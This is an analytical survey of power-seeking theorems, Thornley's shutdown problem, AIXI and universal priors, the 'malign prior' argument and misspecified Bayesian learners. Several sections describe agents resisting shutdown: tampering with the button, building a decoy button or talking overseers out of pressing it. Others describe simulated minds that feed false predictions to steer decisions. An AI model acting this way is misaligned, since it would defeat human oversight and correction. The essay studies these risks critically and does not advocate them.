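The random chooser, in the last column of the table, is an awkward case. It counts as retargetable because it never favours death, so there is nothing for a rearrangement to reverse. By the theorem's standard it tends to seek power, and it does so under all six assignments, but it isn't trying to get anything. If the route to the fruit became dangerous or difficult, it would have no reason to look for another one. The theorem counts the settings under which survival is the more likely result, but people worry about how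 hard an AI would work to survive, which the theorem does not measure.

Even the random chooser needs some competence, because it has to reach the outcome it picks. Turner and Tadepalli point out that turning a steering wheel at random is different from driving to a random destination. They illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a difficult Atari game about collecting treasure. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learned to leave the first room, so no change in the rewards could have made it leave. Suppose a better algorithm can explore three more rooms, where there is a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key there earns more than the sword, swapping the two rewards will make it leave to get the sword.

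Turner and Tadepalli expect training methods to become more retargetable as they improve, since a method that can train a machine for many different tasks is more useful. That seems right, and it means the argument for power-seeking can assume capable, flexible training instead of perfect rationality.

### From most settings to most machines

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some permutations of a reward function are likelier than others, because designers usually try to specify a good one.

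Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, illustrates this point with the example of an old lady who needs help crossing the street. Thorstad values helping her at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. Of the 24 ways to assign these values to the four actions, 18 make a crime the best choice, but this doesn't make Thorstad 75% likely to commit one. Adding more crimes to the list would raise the percentage without making Thorstad any more likely to harm her.

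Thorstad also objects to predicting an agent's choices by counting states. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. Perhaps they do, in which case designers have an easy way to retire a dangerous agent. Or perhaps an intelligent agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike. In that case, the number of states is a poor guide to what it would choose, and the fact that shutdown is only one state gives it little reason to avoid shutdown.

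This is a serious problem for the counting argument but a less serious one for the informal argument, which relied on tools and keys being useful.

Some of Thorstad's other evidence is weaker. The language model GPT-4o refused when asked whether it would give everyone tumours to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gave sensible moral reasons. This suggests that such a system would understand what people meant by the instruction. But describing the right action in a conversation is easier than taking it during a long task.

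In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow grants that an AI's desires are drawn at random and still finds little instrumental convergence. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many goals, but trying to become one would take a lot of time and probably fail. So something can be useful to have but not rational to pursue. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either act.

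Gallow finds that agents are biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving their current desires, and having more choices later. The first bias can be quite small. Suppose an agent can choose one outcome for certain, a second for certain, or a coin toss between a third and a fourth, and how much it likes each outcome is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The value of the coin toss is the average of two draws, so it is less often extreme. The agent prefers the coin toss about 30% of the time, and each certain outcome about 35% of the time. The second bias is controversial, because *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* denies that instrumental rationality requires agents to preserve their goals. Gallow concludes that the biases give at best weak support to the idea that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

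In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), Tarsney replies to Gallow and to an earlier version of Thorstad's paper. In Tarsney's simplest definition, option A gives an agent more power than option B if A makes available every lottery over final outcomes that B does, and some others. An expected utility maximizer with random goals is then more likely than not to choose A. Dreamland doesn't give an agent more power in this sense, because nobody there can bring about what they could have outside.

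An agent is almost certain to choose an option that expands its set of lotteries in every direction, as extra money or energy might, and will accept some small risk to get it. This is because the larger set always contains a slightly better lottery than the one the agent would have picked from the smaller set. The better lottery moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one.

Tarsney's proof assumes expected utility maximization, but this step requires much less. It works for an agent with incomplete preferences if the agent prefers some outcome to another and prefers a higher chance of the outcome it likes more. Every plan in the smaller set is then worse than some plan in the larger one. The agents that Petersen proved invulnerable to sure losses reject any plan that is worse than another available plan, so they would also choose more power.

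The result is weaker if the definition of power includes relabelled outcomes, as it does for Turner and colleagues. Suppose going up gives outcomes A, B and C with probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down offers a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The first is the lottery from going up with A and B swapped, so after relabelling, going down offers everything that going up does, plus one more lottery. But an agent will go up if it prefers A to B and down if it prefers B to A. With random goals, these preferences are equally likely, so the extra lottery doesn't make going down more likely than going up.

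Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may not predict much about most real choices, because they open some possibilities and close others. The exception is an agent with a good chance of absolute or near-absolute power. It could bring about almost any lottery, including nearly all of those it would have had otherwise. Unfortunately, a correct prediction of power-seeking would also matter most in this case.

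### Three theorems about an off switch

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks what would make an agent interfere with a button that shuts it down. Earlier theorems by Soares and others concerned expected utility maximizers. Thornley's three theorems assume less, and they list exactly what they assume:

- An agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent anyone from pressing it, and an agent that prefers the button pressed will try to cause that.
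- If an agent has no preference between two lotteries, anything it prefers to one of them it also prefers to the other, and anything worse than one is worse than the other.
- An agent that is patient enough to be useful will sometimes give something up now to control the button later, and the more patient it is, the more it will give up.

| Condition | Theorems | What it requires | Part of expected utility theory? |
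|---|---|---|---|
| Option set independence | 1, 2, 3 | Preferences between two lotteries don't depend on what else is available | Yes |
| Transitivity | 1, 2, 3 | Liking X at least as much as Y, and Y as Z, means liking X at least as much as Z | Yes |
| Completeness | 2, 3 | The agent can rank any two lotteries | Yes |
| Better chances | 1 | The agent prefers a higher chance of the lottery it prefers | Yes |
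| Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries | 1 | Moving probability between two equally good lotteries makes no difference | Yes |
| Backward induction | 1 | The agent predicts its next choice and takes it into account | No, it concerns planning |
| Indifference to attempted button manipulation | 1 | The agent doesn't care in itself whether it tried to interfere | No, it concerns goals |
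| Pareto indifference | 3 | Only the agent's success at each step and the time of shutdown matter | No, it concerns goals |
| Patience | 3 | The agent will accept less now for enough more later | No, it concerns goals |

The second theorem creates the problem for designers. For example, an agent whose job is to discover facts may have a short life or a long one, and may discover from zero to five facts in either. If it prefers more facts to fewer among lives of the same length, it can lack a preference in at most 6 of the 36 possible pairs of a short life and a long one. It therefore has a preference in at least 30 pairs, and in those the first theorem implies that it will try to control the button if it can.

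The third theorem adds that the agent may give up something it values to keep running. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, and gets no benefit from an extra step in which it discovers nothing. Then it will give up the 50 facts if that keeps it running long enough to discover the 101.

One possible remedy is to train the agent to dislike tampering with the button, which would violate one of the conditions that concern goals, but Thornley doubts that anyone could be confident that it had worked. An agent that has learned not to block the button might still build a decoy button or talk people out of pressing the real one. It might also dislike tampering too little to pass up an unusually good opportunity.

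### Lives of the same length

Another possibility is to give up completeness, which Thornley was already exploring. In the resulting proposal, the agent has preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent up to shutdown. It can prefer a long life with five facts to an equally long one with four, but it has no preference between a long life and a short one, however many facts each contains. With a few further conditions, this implies that the agent maximizes expected utility while ignoring how its actions affect how likely it is to have a life of each length.

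Suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips in a short life and 100 in a long one, and the two are equally likely if it leaves its shutdown button alone. It could raise the chance of a long life to 90% by interfering with the button, but the effort would mean making one fewer paperclip. An ordinary maximizer would interfere, because its expected output would rise from 55 paperclips to 90. An agent with same-length preferences compares 9 paperclips with 10 in a short life, and 99 with 100 in a long one. Interfering is worse in both cases, so it leaves the button alone, even though its goal isn't one people wanted it to have.

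To train such an agent, designers reduce its reward when it keeps choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best policy is then to choose between lengths at random. Thornley and several co-authors tried this on simple reinforcement learning agents, and it worked well, but those agents are far less capable than a system that could persuade its overseers not to press a shutdown button.

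The proposal is open to doubt for reasons besides scale. If resisting shutdown uses no resources, the agent has no preference against it and might resist by chance. If breaking down counts as the end of a trajectory, the agent also won't use resources to avoid breaking down, which could make it much less useful. And the proposal gives up only one part of the idealization. It still relies on the agent to compare expected utilities reliably for each trajectory length, so an agent that reasons badly could resist shutdown by mistake.

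Perfect rationality therefore matters less to the power-seeking argument than the first theorem suggests. An agent can favour options that keep it running without being optimal, and it doesn't need complete preferences to want resources that help with everything it cares about. But complete preferences make a useful agent care often about when it shuts down, and without them a competent agent might not interfere with its shutdown button. The forecast of power-seeking also requires a training method good enough to direct agents towards outcomes that take power to achieve, and goals that call for that power. Which goals training produces is an empirical question that no theorem about rational choice can settle.

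## What does a universal prior prove about intelligent agents?

Two Bayesian agents can see the same coin land heads and still disagree about the next bet if they started with different priors. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of algorithmic information theory, proposed a prior meant for every prediction problem. It gives some probability to every pattern that a computer program could produce, and more to patterns with shorter programs.

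AIXI is an agent that uses a universal prior to choose its actions. If one prior suited every problem, theorists could study AIXI as the ideal intelligent agent without considering its initial beliefs. They have proved a lot about how well such an agent predicts, but much less about how well it acts.

### Tossing coins to write a program

Suppose data arrive as a string of 0s and 1s. Take a universal machine, which is a computer that can run any program, and toss a fair coin to write its program one bit at a time. The Solomonoff prior of a string *x* is the probability that the machine's output begins with *x*:

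λ(*x*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*p*))

Here ℓ(*p*) is the length of a program *p* in bits. The sum covers every program that makes the machine print *x*, except those that only add bits to the end of a shorter one. The coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing any particular 10-bit program, and each extra bit halves the chance, so short programs contribute most. Ordinary conditionalization gives λ(*x*1)/λ(*x*) as the probability that the next bit is 1.

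*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) gives the example of a string that starts with ten zeros. Two lines of Python will print zeros forever, while a program that switches to ones after the tenth zero also needs a counter, which makes it longer. So it seems the prior should favour another zero.

Some programs print a few bits and then run forever without printing another, so the probabilities of the two possible next bits can sum to less than 1. Theorists either rescale the probabilities to sum to 1 or treat the shortfall as the chance that the data stop.

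The prior is also a weighted average, or mixture, of hypotheses:

ξ(*x*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × μᵢ(*x*)

Here μᵢ(*x*) is the probability of the string according to hypothesis *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that hypothesis's weight in the prior. A weight of 2^(−20), or about one in a million, corresponds to 20 bits.

### What 20 bits can buy

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, derives the prior's main guarantee in a few lines. Nothing in the sum is negative, so the total is at least as large as any single term:

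ξ(*x*) ≥ *w*ᵢ × μᵢ(*x*)

This is the dominance inequality. To see what it implies, score predictors by log loss. A predictor that gave probability *p* to the bit that arrives loses −log₂ *p* bits, which is nothing if it was certain and one bit if it thought the chances were even. The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its successive bits, so a predictor's total loss is −log₂ of the probability it gave the string. Taking logarithms of the inequality then gives

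(total loss of the mixture) − (total loss of hypothesis *i*) ≤ −log₂ *w*ᵢ.

A hypothesis that takes 20 bits to describe can therefore beat the mixture by at most 20 bits in total, however long the data run. Suppose the data are a thousand zeros and the hypothesis "always zero" takes 20 bits to describe. A predictor that always gives zero a 50% chance loses 1,000 bits, while the mixture loses at most 20. The mixture can give the next zero a chance of 50% or less at most 20 times, because it loses at least one bit each time it does.

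The 20-bit bound holds for every possible string, even if none of the hypotheses is true. If one of them is true, a condition called realizability, then by a second theorem the mixture's predictions converge to the true probabilities with probability 1.

The bound also holds without Occam's razor, because any positive weights give the same inequality. Sterkenburg points out that one can define exactly the same family of priors without giving short programs a special role. He concludes that dominance explains why the priors predict well, and that it isn't clear what simplicity adds.

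### Why good prediction doesn't produce good action

AIXI replaces the hypotheses about strings with environments that respond to what the agent does. Let *K*(ν) be the length of the shortest program for environment ν, and let *V*(π, ν) be the reward that policy π earns there, discounted over time and scaled to lie between 0 and 1. AIXI is the policy that maximizes

Σ 2^(−*K*(ν)) × *V*(π, ν).

AIXI is the policy with the highest average reward across all computable environments, under a prior that gives simpler environments more weight. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter later proposed this same average as a measure of intelligence, which makes AIXI the most intelligent agent by definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains that no other agent has a higher expected reward under this prior, but another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

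Researchers conjectured that AIXI would eventually act optimally in any computable environment, according to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), but the conjecture is false.

A predictor sees the next bit regardless of what it predicted, but an agent sees only the results of the action it took. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) explains that AIXI learns to predict the results of its own policy but not, in general, the results of actions it never tries. The paper then constructs priors that exploit this limitation.

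"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a *dogmatic prior* that can make AIXI follow almost any policy, such as doing nothing. For that policy, the prior gives a "hell" environment ten times the weight of the ordinary mixture. Hell looks just like the ordinary mixture as long as the agent does nothing, but if the agent ever does anything else, it gets zero reward forever. The prior is still universal because every computable environment still has a positive weight.

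While the agent does nothing, both hypotheses predict the same data, so no evidence can change the ratio of ten to one. The agent believes that any other action has a 10/11 chance of bringing no reward and a 1/11 chance of bringing a reward of at most 1, so it values that action at no more than 1/11, or about 0.09. As long as it expects to earn more than 0.1 by doing nothing, it will keep doing nothing and never find out that hell doesn't exist.

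AIXI can then do worse than guessing. Suppose it earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and its dogma is a policy that gets only every third bit right. It will keep averaging 1/3 of a point per bit, while tossing a coin would average 1/2.

For agents with a finite lifetime, Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior*, which scrambles the effects of the agent's actions so that every policy looks equally good. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a *Gödel prior* for AIXItl, a version of AIXI with limited running time that searches for proofs that its policies are good. With this prior, AIXItl never takes any action.

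Shah showed that any policy maximizes some utility function. Leike and Hutter got a similar result by varying the prior instead of the goal. They showed that any computable policy is almost exactly what AIXI would do under some universal prior. An AIXI with a dogmatic prior can therefore score close to the minimum on an intelligence measure based on a different universal Turing machine, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum on a measure based on yet another.

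AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy dominates it across the computable environments, but every other policy is Pareto optimal too. For any policy and any rival, there is a computable environment that rewards the policy forever after the first relevant choice on which the two differ, and gives the rival nothing.

Extra exploration helps. In Thompson sampling, an agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and acts for a while as if it were true. Another algorithm, BayesExp, provably approaches optimal performance on average over time, whichever machine defines its prior. But it has to try actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet this standard by falling into a trap with no way out and then behaving optimally inside it, so meeting the standard doesn't show that an agent is safe.

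Leike and Hutter mention an important exception, which is that the Bayes-optimal policy does learn to act optimally if all the possible environments are Markov decision processes in which the agent can always recover from its mistakes, and if the agent looks far enough ahead. The trouble arises when the agent avoids actions it believes could cause permanent harm, but its prior may be wrong about which actions those are. Agents would face this problem in much of the real world too.

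### Which machine, and who could run it?

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it. Any universal machine can run another's programs if it first reads an interpreter, so changing machines adds at most the interpreter's length to the program for each hypothesis. For prediction this is only a constant, but it can be huge. Neth describes "gruesome" machines on which switching from zeros to ones is simpler than continuing with zeros. A predictor based on such a machine may assign a high probability to a one after a long run of zeros.

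Even a small constant can be disastrous when an agent uses the prior to choose actions. A machine that produces the dogmatic prior above needs at most four extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. Leike and Hutter consider such machines unnatural, but they have no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Requiring a natural machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine leaves open how to choose the reference machine.

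The other difficulty is that no computer can calculate the Solomonoff prior. An argument published by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963 shows why. For any computable predictor, we can generate a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most 50%. This sequence is computable, because the predictor is, but the predictor never does better than chance on it. For a predictor that always gives 50%, the sequence could be endless zeros. So no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern.

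Defenders of Solomonoff's approach have an answer to each problem. Different universal priors almost surely converge as the data accumulate, so the choice of machine matters less and less. And although nobody can calculate the prior, programs can approximate it, for example by limiting how long they search for short descriptions. Neth objects that these answers don't work together. Each computable approximation gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and two approximations may rule out different sequences. The approximations are then no longer guaranteed to converge, and more shared evidence can even drive them towards complete disagreement.

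Sterkenburg is also sceptical of approximation as a goal. Any computable predictor can count as an approximation to Solomonoff's ideal, given a suitable choice of machine and time limit. Aiming to approximate the ideal therefore gives no guidance on which predictor to build, except perhaps that it should include as many hypotheses as possible.

These objections defeat the claim to universality but not the 20-bit bound. A comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposes using only programs below a certain length and running time. If about a million programs qualify and get equal weight, their mixture is computable and never falls more than 20 bits behind the best of them. Putnam's construction produces a sequence that none of those programs can predict well. Setting the limits therefore involves an assumption about the world, and the mixture may perform badly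 when that assumption is false.

### Could the prior contain hostile minds?

In a 2016 blog post, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that the universal prior is "malign". His argument starts from the fact that the prior weights a program by its length, regardless of how long the program takes to run.

Mark Xu develops the argument in *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*. Some very short programs simulate whole universes. Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, takes between 6 and 96 bytes of code, depending on the programming language. Xu guesses that 10 to 1,000 bytes would be enough to specify a universe in which intelligent life evolves, along with a place to read its output.

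The inhabitants might discover that their physics is simple and that their actions affect the universal prior. If they wanted to influence other universes, they could look for people there who use the prior to make important decisions. They would simulate those people's world and output accurate predictions of their data, so that the inhabitants' program wouldn't be ruled out. Then, at a critical moment, they would output a false prediction to steer the decision.

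Xu argues that the false prediction doesn't have to make the program longer, and so less likely, than an honest one, because the inhabitants come up with the deception themselves and nobody has to write it into the program. They can also concentrate on a few targets. Xu guesses that they would care about only one in a million to one in a billion versions of the prior, and one decision in a thousand. Ignoring the rest would help them as much as shortening their program by 30 to 40 bits.

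The 20-bit bound offers little protection. Suppose programs like this hold half the weight and all wrongly predict a 1 at the critical moment, while the others correctly predict a 0. The mixture gives 0 a probability of 1/2, so its log loss is one bit, no matter how much depends on the prediction.

*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* traces part of the problem to the assumption that the agent is separate from its environment. A hypothesis that describes our universe directly has to specify the laws of physics and where in the universe the data come from. We know that our data come from a place where something is making predictions, which rules out the inside of a star. Solomonoff induction doesn't start with this information because it doesn't model itself as a computation inside the world. Hypotheses about simulators who care only about decision makers include much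 of this information without having to specify it separately.

The post's guess is still that the prior isn't malign in practice. The hostile universe would have to be simple, evolve life fairly quickly, and have enormous computing power, and its inhabitants would have to care a great deal about other universes. Their program would also lose weight whenever it predicted an intervention that didn't happen.

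The steps of the argument need different amounts of computation:

| Step | Does it need unlimited computation? |
|---|---|
| Programs that simulate universes have substantial weight | Not strictly, but the prior must tolerate extremely slow programs |
| The inhabitants work out who uses the prior and what those people will see | Yes if they must calculate the prior exactly, which no program can do; no if rough reasoning is enough |
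| They predict accurately for a long time | No, but they need enough computing power to simulate or predict the other world |
| They make one false prediction | No |

Nostalgebraist's blog post *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument* disputes the second step. It argues that the inhabitants live inside a computer program, so they can't calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. At best they can simulate people who use a computable substitute. But a practical substitute would favour fast programs, and the inhabitants' program is very slow because it has to simulate a whole universe. So they can't influence a practical prior, although they can understand it, and they don't understand the universal prior well enough to use the influence they have over it.

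If the substitute runs the inhabitants' own program, the inhabitants also have to simulate themselves, and the copy always runs more slowly than they do. By the time their simulation reaches the moment when someone reads their output, that moment has already passed for them.

A reply in the discussion compares the inhabitants to one of ten experts advising a government. The expert can guess which signals of trustworthiness officials will look for without building a copy of the government. According to the same exchange, even a finite set of programs that always halt could include universes with clever inhabitants. The argument could therefore work without uncomputable powers, but only for a prior with an absurdly long time limit.

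In practice, then, the argument is a good reason to penalize slow programs, but weak evidence that any system people could build has hostile universes in its prior. Even with that penalty, a learning algorithm that searches through programs inefficiently may find one that predicts efficiently and has aims of its own. This could happen without a simulated universe or infinite computing power.

### Can an impossible agent teach us about real ones?

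AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks that ideal Bayesians are a poor guide to advanced AI. Ngo compares calling real agents "boundedly rational" to developing a theory of infinitely large animals and then describing real animals as "boundedly sized". Ngo thinks we can't learn much from an ideal Bayesian about systems that have to reason, because it doesn't have to.

Someone who models conflicts between AI systems replied that concepts such as costly signalling are indispensable and that nobody can state them precisely without a formal model of beliefs and preferences. Ngo agreed that the concepts are indispensable but doubted that they had to be precise.

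Demski and Garrabrant accept that a theory of agents may describe something no one could run. They object to AIXI because it resembles Alexei, who plays his video game from outside, while the agents we need to understand are more like Emmy, who is part of her environment. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. AIXI considers only computable environments but is itself uncomputable, so none of its hypotheses contains AIXI or another agent like it.

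nostalgebraist suggests a useful test from physics. Setting a small quantity to zero often causes only a small error, but sometimes it removes the very thing that matters. The boundary layer of air around an aeroplane wing is extremely thin, yet anyone who leaves it out will get the forces on the wing badly wrong. An ideal is informative about real systems if its properties change gradually as the idealization is relaxed.

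By this test, some lessons from the ideal are reliable and some are misleading. The 20-bit bound holds for a mixture of any size, from two hypotheses to infinitely many. But no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, however much hardware it has. Solomonoff's ideal therefore differs from Shannon's perfect chess player, whose search is finite but too long to run. The problem of the dogmatic prior does carry over, because Leike and Hutter's argument applies to Bayesian agents generally when someone can choose the prior freely. An ordinary finite agent can also avoid an action for fear of an imaginary punishment, and so never discover that the punishment is imaginary.

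Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, use AIXI as an upper bound on machine intelligence, at the far end of a scale that includes human-level AI and superintelligence. They compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern combustion engine. The comparison is a little generous to AIXI, because its score depends on a choice of programming language and the limits thermodynamics sets on an engine don't. Genewein and colleagues accept that this dependence may matter in practice. They also note that a large trained model may beat AIXI on any particular set of benchmarks, and that AIXI is certain to win only once the range of tasks is broad enough. The upper bound makes it reasonable to think of intelligence as a scale that continues well past human beings. But because an agent that does nothing is also near the top for some choice of programming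 language, we can't infer from the bound how a system near the top would behave.

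## What goes wrong when the truth is outside the agent's hypotheses?

AIXI can consider every computable world because it is a mathematical ideal. A real agent has to store its hypotheses and calculate with them on hardware that is part of the world, so an exact hypothesis about the world would have to describe the agent too. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the agent's model of itself would then be as big as the whole agent, leaving no room for anything else.

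On the podcast AXRP, Kosoy made a related argument. An agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must take less computation than the agent does, which makes the agent too complex to appear in its own hypothesis class. Kosoy concludes that Bayesian agents have a "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity". Demski and Garrabrant are less critical, at least of AIXI, because the bound on its log loss holds in any world. For prediction, only the predictors AIXI is compared with have to be assumed computable. But the known results about how well AIXI acts all assume realizability.

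A reader of *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* objected that a learner doesn't always have to simulate the truth to find it. Suppose an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of the largest group in which every pair is connected, or the size of the largest group in which no pair is. Both are infeasible to calculate for large networks. But the learner can tell them apart by asking about a network of 100 points all connected to each other, for which the answer is 100 in the first case and 1 in the second. Kosoy replied that such cases are rare outside contrived examples. Kosoy finds it extremely implausible that people could write down a hypothesis class that contains the exact truth about the universe and that a learner could feasibly learn.

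### When is a wrong model good enough?

A real agent's hypotheses are all false, so the important question is how much harm this does. The harm can vary widely, as a coin predictor that uses Laplace's rule shows.

If tosses strictly alternate, starting with heads, the predictor's forecast of about one half is usable for estimating how many of the next thousand tosses will be heads, but useless for betting on the next toss. After 999 tosses, for example, the predictor gives heads a probability of 501/1001, and the next toss is tails.

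If the runs double in length, the predictor does worse. At the end of each run, it expects the run to continue:

| Tosses so far | Run that has just ended | Probability that the next toss is the same |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 head | 2/3 |
| 3 | 2 tails | 3/5 |
| 7 | 4 heads | 2/3 |
| 15 | 8 tails | 11/17 |
| 31 | 16 heads | 2/3 |

Suppose a Bayesian predictor assumes that a coin has a fixed bias and starts with no preference for either side, but the tosses come in alternating runs of heads and tails, starting with a single toss and doubling in length each time. The predictor takes longer to adjust to each new run. It favours the wrong side for the first 5 tosses of the run of 16, the first 11 of the run of 32, and the first 21 of the run of 64. It still does almost as well as the best fixed bias, as the log-loss bound guarantees, but every fixed bias predicts this sequence poorly. Someone who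 expected each toss to repeat the last would make only one mistake per run.

Kosoy says that guarantees for misspecified Bayesians are sometimes available if the environment is ergodic, which roughly means that it settles into a stable statistical pattern, unlike the doubling runs. But she considers this a very strong assumption, because physical systems settle down this way when they reach thermodynamic equilibrium, and everything interesting happens before then.

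### What can fail besides prediction

Demski and Garrabrant list several things that can go wrong without realizability, even for an agent that predicts nearly as well as its best hypothesis.

If none of a Bayesian agent's hypotheses is true, its beliefs may never settle. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, describe a learner that considers only two coins, one that lands heads 20% of the time and one that does so 80% of the time. The real coin is fair. Each head multiplies the odds on the second coin by four, and each tail divides them by four. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a one in three chance that heads or tails will be ahead by at least 100, which gives the learner odds of at least 4^100 to 1 in favor of one coin. But the lead keeps switching between heads and tails, so the learner will be practically certain of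 one false hypothesis and later just as certain of the other.

An agent's confidence may be wrong even when its beliefs settle. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, explains that under standard conditions the posterior centres on the hypothesis closest to the truth, meaning the one with the lowest expected log loss. But the spread of the posterior no longer measures how far off the estimate is likely to be. Suppose a faulty recorder writes down every coin toss twice, and the learner treats all the records as independent. The learner's estimate will approach the coin's true bias, but its 95% intervals will contain that bias only about 83% of the time. More data won't fix this, though it usually reduces the influence of a poor prior. Log loss also has no upper limit, so one outlier can shift an estimate a long way.

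An agent can predict its observations well and still be wrong about facts it doesn't observe. If its thermometer reads two degrees too high and none of its hypotheses allows for faulty thermometers, it will forecast the readings well but always overestimate the temperature. It can also be wrong about causes. If it knows that barometers fall before storms, but has no hypothesis in which air pressure affects both, it may try to prevent a storm by holding the barometer's needle still.

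A wrong model can do even more damage when the agent's actions determine which data it gets. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, study Thompson sampling by a learner with two models, both of which may be false. One of their examples is a firm that has to choose between a high and a low price. Suppose its average daily profits are as follows:

| | High price | Low price |
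|---|---|---|
| According to model A | 10 | 4 |
| According to model B | 3 | 9 |
| In market 1 | 8 | 9 |
| In market 2 | 5 | 6 |

In market 1, the high price earns about 8, which is closer to model A's forecast than to model B's. Charging the high price therefore supports model A, which recommends the high price. Likewise, charging the low price supports model B, which recommends the low price. The firm eventually settles on one model, partly by luck, and if that model is A, it loses 1 a day forever. In market 2, the high price earns about 5, which supports B, so the firm lowers its price. It then earns about 6, which supports A, so it raises the price again, and it keeps switching forever even though the market doesn't change.

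Dai and colleagues prove that when the two models recommend different actions, the only other possibility is that one model fits better whatever the firm does. The firm then settles on that model, which may still recommend the wrong price.

### Easy data that mislead a Bayesian

These examples use very small hypothesis classes, so one might expect a larger class to solve the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen tested Bayesian learning on linear regression, one of the most common methods in statistics. The task was to predict a number *Y* from 50 variables, of which only the first four mattered:

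*Y* = 0.1 × (*X*₁ + *X*₂ + *X*₃ + *X*₄) + noise

The learner averaged over models that used none of the variables, the first one, the first two, and so on up to all 50. Every model assumed that the noise had the same variance everywhere, which was true in one version of the experiment. In the other version, a fair coin flip determined the type of each data point. On heads, all the variables and *Y* were exactly zero. On tails, the point was an ordinary one but with twice the noise variance, which kept the average noise variance over all points the same.

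The learner did very well when its noise assumption was true. When the assumption was false, its squared prediction error over roughly the first 100 points was about three times that of the best model, even though the zero points lie exactly on the line it is trying to find and that line is in its hypothesis class. It gave most of its probability to models with far too many variables and overestimated how accurate its predictions were. It eventually recovered, but this took much longer when it had 100 variables to choose from. Several standard non-Bayesian methods of choosing a model also had severe problems with these data.

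The trouble came from the mixture of hypotheses, which was very confident near zero, where half the data were. This gave it a lower log loss than any single hypothesis, although the hypotheses in it predicted the other points badly. After about 90 points, the mixture had a lead over the best single hypothesis that had a probability of less than one in ten trillion under the learner's own prior. A learner that checked for such leads could have noticed that its assumptions were false.

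The proposed repair is to learn more slowly, by raising the likelihood, which is the probability a hypothesis gives to the data, to a power η below 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η at 1/2, each head in the two-coin example would multiply the odds by two instead of four. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes algorithm tries values of η from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and scores how well a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior predicts the next point on average. It then picks the value with the best total score. Because it scores single hypotheses, it doesn't reward a mixture for predicting better than the hypotheses in it. With SafeBayes, the learner needed about twice as many data points as it did when its assumptions were true, which is reasonable when half the points carry almost no information.

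Grünwald and van Ommen acknowledge that they chose their data to cause trouble, and that nobody yet knows how often such failures happen with real data. *Predictive performance of power posteriors* (2024) proves that changing η makes no real difference to predictions in moderate or large samples, once the posterior has concentrated. This is compatible with Grünwald and van Ommen's result because their regression learner failed before its posterior had concentrated. Adjusting η therefore helps most when data are scarce compared with the number of hypotheses. It doesn't solve misspecification in general, and Jewson notes that a single η usually can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter at once.

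### Can two learners both be right about each other?

In these cases realizability is false, but it could have been true. When learners interact with each other, it can be impossible for all of them to have the truth among their hypotheses.

In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Suppose that neither randomizes, and that each has the other's strategy in their hypothesis class and learns to predict it. Ann will then show whatever Bob is about to show, and Bob will show the opposite of what Ann is about to show. They can't both succeed, so at least one of them has failed to learn to predict the other.

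In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that if each player in a repeated game gives some probability to the others' actual strategies and plays optimally given its beliefs, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. It is hard to find hypothesis classes that allow both conditions to hold. The optimal strategy for a player with beliefs about a class is often outside that class, so the other players have no hypothesis that describes it. Finding a large class that contains its own optimal strategies is called the grain of truth problem.

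Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, describe a small class of strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Every strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. A player who believes they are facing one of these strategies has a best reply that is also in the class, however they spread their belief among them. But if we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be in the class. The economist John Nachbar proved that in many games no class can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. One condition is, roughly, that every randomized strategy in the class has a deterministic counterpart.

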